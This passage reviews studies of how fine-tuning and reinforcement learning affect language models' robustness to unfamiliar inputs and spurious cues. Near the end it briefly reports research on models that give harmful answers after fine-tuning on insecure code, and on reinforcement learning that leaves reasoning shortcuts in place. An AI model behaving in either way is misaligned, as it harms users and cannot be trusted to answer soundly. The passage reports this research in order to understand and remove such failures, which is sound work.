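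The main study of larger models is by Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 10,000 examples from SNLI, using OpenAI's and Google's paid fine-tuning services, which don't give customers access to the weights. They tested the models on natural language inference datasets from other sources. They called a test "challenging" if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it and "standard" otherwise. The table shows average accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

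| Model | SNLI | Challenging tests | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.0 → 92.5 | 64.8 → 59.6 | 83.0 → 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 82.4 → 92.6 | 76.9 → 65.9 | 79.2 → 81.4 |

Gemini lost 11 points on the six challenging tests, and about two thirds of that loss came from COPA-NLI and INLI-I. COPA-NLI tests whether a model can identify the more likely of two causes or effects. INLI-I contains hypotheses that a premise implies without stating. For example, if the neighbours whisper as Mrs. Lopez drops litter on her garden, the implied hypothesis is that they dislike how she keeps it. Gemini's accuracy on INLI-I fell from 85.1% to 58.8%. Since these pairs are all entailments, the model could have learned a stricter standard for entailment from SNLI, rather than become worse at understanding the sentences.

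Before fine-tuning, the models saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step, whereas the fine-tuned models answered directly, so some of the loss may come from skipping the reasoning. Stacey and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on maths, where fine-tuning on one dataset raised average accuracy on seven others from 15.9% to 19.1%. The low scores suggest that neither version reasoned at length. Testing a model fine-tuned to reason before answering SNLI questions would help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of skipping the reasoning.

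GPT-4o-mini scored between 59.6% and 59.7% on the challenging tests whether it trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 examples, so most of the drop in accuracy had happened by 5,000. Even after this drop, it did much better than older models such as DeBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, which scored 48.4% on the same tests after training on all 550,000 SNLI examples.

A similar pattern appears in models that answer questions about videos. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy on the Perception Test benchmark by 17.0 points when it was given only the question text, but left its accuracy unchanged when it was also given the video. The model had come to rely more on the wording of the question and less on the video, and this shift could not be seen from overall accuracy.

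### Replacing part of the training set

Customers of a fine-tuning service cannot change the loss function or follow the model's predictions on each example during training. This rules out most of the remedies that researchers developed for BERT, including selection by forgetting. Stacey and colleagues therefore changed only the training data:

1. Fine-tune the original model on 10,000 random SNLI examples.
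2. Use this first model to score another 10,000 examples that it has not seen.
3. Select up to 500 of the hardest new examples for each of the three labels.
4. Remove the same number of old examples with each label, chosen at random.
5. Fine-tune the original model again, from the start, on the revised 10,000.

At least 85% of the final training set is an ordinary sample, and no model trains on the hard examples alone. The first model only helps select examples, much as in Just Train Twice. In continued training on forgettable examples, by contrast, the first-stage model is then trained only on those examples. Matching the labels also ensures that gains can't come from a changed label mix. Each fine-tuning run of GPT-4o-mini costs about $5 because the training set stays the same size.

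Besides selecting misclassified examples, the researchers tried three ways of finding or making hard examples. Uncertainty sampling takes the examples with the highest entropy. Difficulty scoring has the original model rate each labelled example from 1 to 10. Concatenation joins three hypotheses that share a premise into one longer hypothesis. The result is a contradiction if any part is a contradiction, neutral if any part is neutral and none is a contradiction, and otherwise an entailment.

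The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, averaged over five runs. For the last two columns, the researchers inspected 50 examples per method by hand.

| Replacement examples | SNLI | Challenging | Standard | Difficulty (1–10) | Annotation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47% | 59.62% | 79.63% | 3.84 | 4% |
| Random | 92.55% | 59.51% | 79.16% | | |
| Misclassified | 92.32% | 59.39% | 78.62% | 5.92 | 54% |
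| Rated difficult | 92.66% | 60.46% | 79.92% | 4.44 | 16% |
| Concatenated | 92.56% | 60.77% | 78.93% | | |
| Most uncertain | 92.80% | 61.07% | 80.28% | 5.26 | 24% |

Uncertainty sampling did best, adding 1.45 points on the challenging tests with no loss on SNLI. This recovered a little over a quarter of the points lost to fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini with no fine-tuning still scored higher on these tests, at 64.8%, so a developer who cares mainly about unusual inputs would do better not to fine-tune the model.

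With five runs, none of the gains that selection produced on the challenging tests was statistically significant. The researchers then repeated uncertainty sampling and the baseline with 20 runs each. The gain on the challenging tests shrank to 0.94 points (from 59.57% to 60.51%) but was statistically significant. The 0.15-point rise in SNLI accuracy was also significant, but the change on the standard tests was not.

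Most of the gain from uncertainty sampling comes from one test, COPA-NLI, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.7 points gained in total over the six challenging tests. In the 20-run experiment, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on COPA-NLI and by an average of only 0.2 on the other five. The significant result is therefore mostly evidence about the kind of question in COPA-NLI. COPA-NLI is also one of the noisiest tests, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points between runs of uncertainty sampling.

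Repeating the experiment with MNLI as the training set gave more encouraging results. The average gain was about the same, 1.42 points, but it came from different test sets. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI and by 2.4 points on INLI-I, while accuracy on COPA-NLI stayed at chance. These results are again averages of only five runs.

None of the tests targets a single spurious cue as HANS does, and Stacey and colleagues did not measure how many of the selected examples contradicted such a cue. The gains are evidence that training on hard examples improves performance on hard tests. It is unknown whether the model also relied less on word overlap or negation.

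### Why misclassified examples did not help

Misclassified examples were the most difficult, but the researcher who inspected them disagreed with 54% of their labels. The researcher disagreed with 24% of the labels for uncertain examples, 16% for examples the model rated difficult and 4% for the original data. With only 50 examples per method, the three higher rates each have a margin of error of 10 to 14 points. The gap between 54% and 24% is too large to be chance, but the gap between 24% and 16% could be. The rates also reflect one person's judgement, and annotators often disagree about natural language inference.

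The number of examples selected matters as well as the label error rate. The first model got about 7.5% of SNLI's test examples wrong, so it probably misclassified around 750 of the 10,000 candidates, half of the 1,500 that the method could use. At the measured label error rates, selecting misclassified examples would have added about 400 wrong labels and 350 correctly labelled hard examples. Uncertainty sampling would have added about 360 wrong labels and 1,140 correct ones. On this estimate, wrong labels did similar harm under both methods, and uncertainty sampling did better because it found over three times as many correctly labelled examples.

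Filtering out the likely errors, by keeping only uncertain examples that the first model had classified correctly, lowered accuracy on the challenging tests to 59.51%, just below the baseline. Most of the difference again came from COPA-NLI. Like other filters based on a model's predictions, this one also discards correctly labelled counterexamples that the model gets wrong.

Using more hard examples did not help either. Accuracy on the challenging tests was 61.1% with a limit of 500 per label, 59.4% with 1,000 and 60.2% with 1,500. Stacey and colleagues suggest that too many hard examples distort the training set, but the middle limit did worst, which looks more like variation between runs than a steady effect of adding examples. Accuracy on the standard tests rose with each increase, from 80.3% to 81.3%.

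### Writing new examples instead

The researchers also used replacement training examples written by GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as railways and medical procedures. Short, simple examples raised accuracy on the standard tests by 3.7 points but lowered it slightly on the challenging ones. Longer premises, with hypotheses that drew on several sentences, raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the standard tests and 1.25 points on the challenging ones. Both gains were statistically significant across five runs.

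To check the labels of the complex examples, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label each one eight times and kept it only if all eight answers agreed. Without this step, accuracy on the challenging tests was 2.3 points lower. The same kind of data raised Gemini's score on those tests by 2.8 points but lowered the score of Cohere's Command R by 1.2. Gemini's improved score of 68.7% was still 8 points below its score before fine-tuning.

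Generated examples may work better than selected ones because they add topics and sentence patterns that SNLI lacks. That would explain why they did not improve results on the standard tests when the training set was MNLI, which already covers five kinds of text.

### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

Many developers now train generative models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average:

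Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

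*Hard Examples Are All You Need* ranked the training problems by how often the original model solved them, then compared different 10% subsets. The two tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and tracking seven objects as people swap them. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
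| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Swapped objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Swapped objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Training on the hardest problems gave the best results in every row. The paper stresses the lead over training on the easiest problems, which reaches 31 points on GSM8K. A developer would otherwise use a random sample, and the lead over that is only 1 to 5 points on GSM8K. The lead over a random sample is larger for two models on the swapping task, but each subset for that task had only about 12 problems.

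There is very little evidence of gains outside the training distribution. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 15 questions from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, and counted a question as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. Training on the hardest problems raised the number solved from five (33.3%) to six (40.0%), while training on medium problems lowered it from five to four.

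Hard problems helped because they kept producing mixed results. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of updates on the hardest subset had both correct and incorrect attempts, compared with 19% on the random subset and 4% on the easiest. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of a mixed result in G independent attempts is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts at a problem, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% when the model's success rate p is 0.5, and 34% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. Hard and easy problems therefore start out equally informative, but training moves p towards 0.5 for the hard ones and towards 1 for the easy ones. If the model can never solve a problem, the chance of a mixed result stays at zero.

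That last case probably explains why other studies disagree. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), three mathematics models got their best average scores from training on problems of medium difficulty, 0.5 to 1 point above training on everything. Training only on hard problems, which the paper associates with attempts that never succeed, lowered the averages by 1.1 to 11.2 points. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on the hardest level of a mathematics test after training on the three easier levels (14.9%) than on all five (12.5%). Which problems are too hard depends on the model and changes during training, so a subset that suits one model may be useless for a weaker one. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) treats it as an open question whether always choosing problems of intermediate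 difficulty is enough.

The limit comes from GRPO's reward rather than from the difficulty of the problems. In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger model's probabilities for each word, so it gets information even from a failed attempt. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) trained models on single problems and found that harder ones often worked better. Accuracy on other problems kept rising even when the student never solved the one it was training on.

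These studies select problems by difficulty and do not test whether the selected problems contradict a spurious cue. GRPO alone should provide some protection. Once a model has learned a cue, it succeeds on every attempt at problems where the cue gives the right answer, so it stops learning from them and only the counterexamples can still change it. But if the model also follows the cue on every attempt at a counterexample, all of those attempts fail and it learns nothing from them either. Rewarding only the final answer can then leave the shortcut in place. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on stories about what characters believe, with questions that could be answered by a shortcut. The training lowered a judge model's rating of the logic in the model's reasoning from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10.

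### How three training methods respond to spurious data

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the training data contained a spurious pattern. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with each of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two responses, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses marked as good or bad.

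The spurious pattern appeared in either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one dataset, the good answers to questions about a passage contained a date and the bad ones did not. In another, every good answer was "no answer". The table gives average accuracy over the three models, first with 10% spurious data and then with 90%.

| Task and pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
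| Maths, answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passages, certain common words | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passages, dates | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages, answer late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Passages, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

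On two further instruction tasks, average accuracy was at most 13% throughout, too low to show much.

More spurious data did little harm when a model could follow the spurious pattern and still answer correctly. For example, a solution can include the word "in" and still end with the right number. Accuracy collapsed when the pattern was itself a wrong answer, such as "no answer". Accuracy alone can therefore miss a cue that a generative model has learned. A direct test would count how often the model adds needless dates.

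Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the preference methods are more robust in maths, and that supervised fine-tuning remains better at answering questions about passages. Those conclusions rest largely on performance differences already present with 10% spurious data. Without results from a version trained on clean data, or the original models' scores, we can't tell how much the spurious pattern contributed to those differences.

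The training settings also differed. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO made one at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and KTO made one at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Learning rate times passes is 20 times as large for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO. This comparison is crude because the loss functions also differ, but DPO models may have learned less of the pattern simply because training changed them less. That would also explain why supervised fine-tuning had both the largest fall and the largest rise in the table.

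### Newer models and cues without counterexamples

A limited search found no repeat of the experiment by Stacey and colleagues on a model released in 2026. They used the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini, and newer models may lose either more or less accuracy through fine-tuning. The most similar recent paper is *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), which uses gradients, a measure of how each example would change the model's weights, to detect training examples that promote shortcuts. It then suppresses what the model would learn from them.

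A selection model cannot find counterexamples to a cue that every training example shares. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, studied one such case, a dataset of insecure computer code in which every example seems to come from someone hiding malicious intent. Models fine-tuned on it also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In earlier work, the same kind of code in an educational setting did not have this effect, so the apparent intent matters as well as the code.

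Their remedy fine-tunes the model once, finds the strongest direction in the weight changes, and then fine-tunes the original model again while blocking movement in that direction. In a model with 32 billion parameters, it removed all measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. The method assumes that the strongest direction corresponds to the unwanted feature, but with a simple task or a weak cue, that direction could correspond to the task instead.

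When the cue is known, a developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct its predictions in use. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, use a second model to rewrite each input with every value of the cue, then average the original model's predictions across the versions. For example, if the task is to predict someone's occupation from a biography, the second model changes the names and pronouns to produce versions for different genders. On two text classification tasks with six language models, this often worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the cue and the label were unrelated. The method needs no labelled examples, but the second model must change only the cue, which would be much harder for word overlap than for gender.
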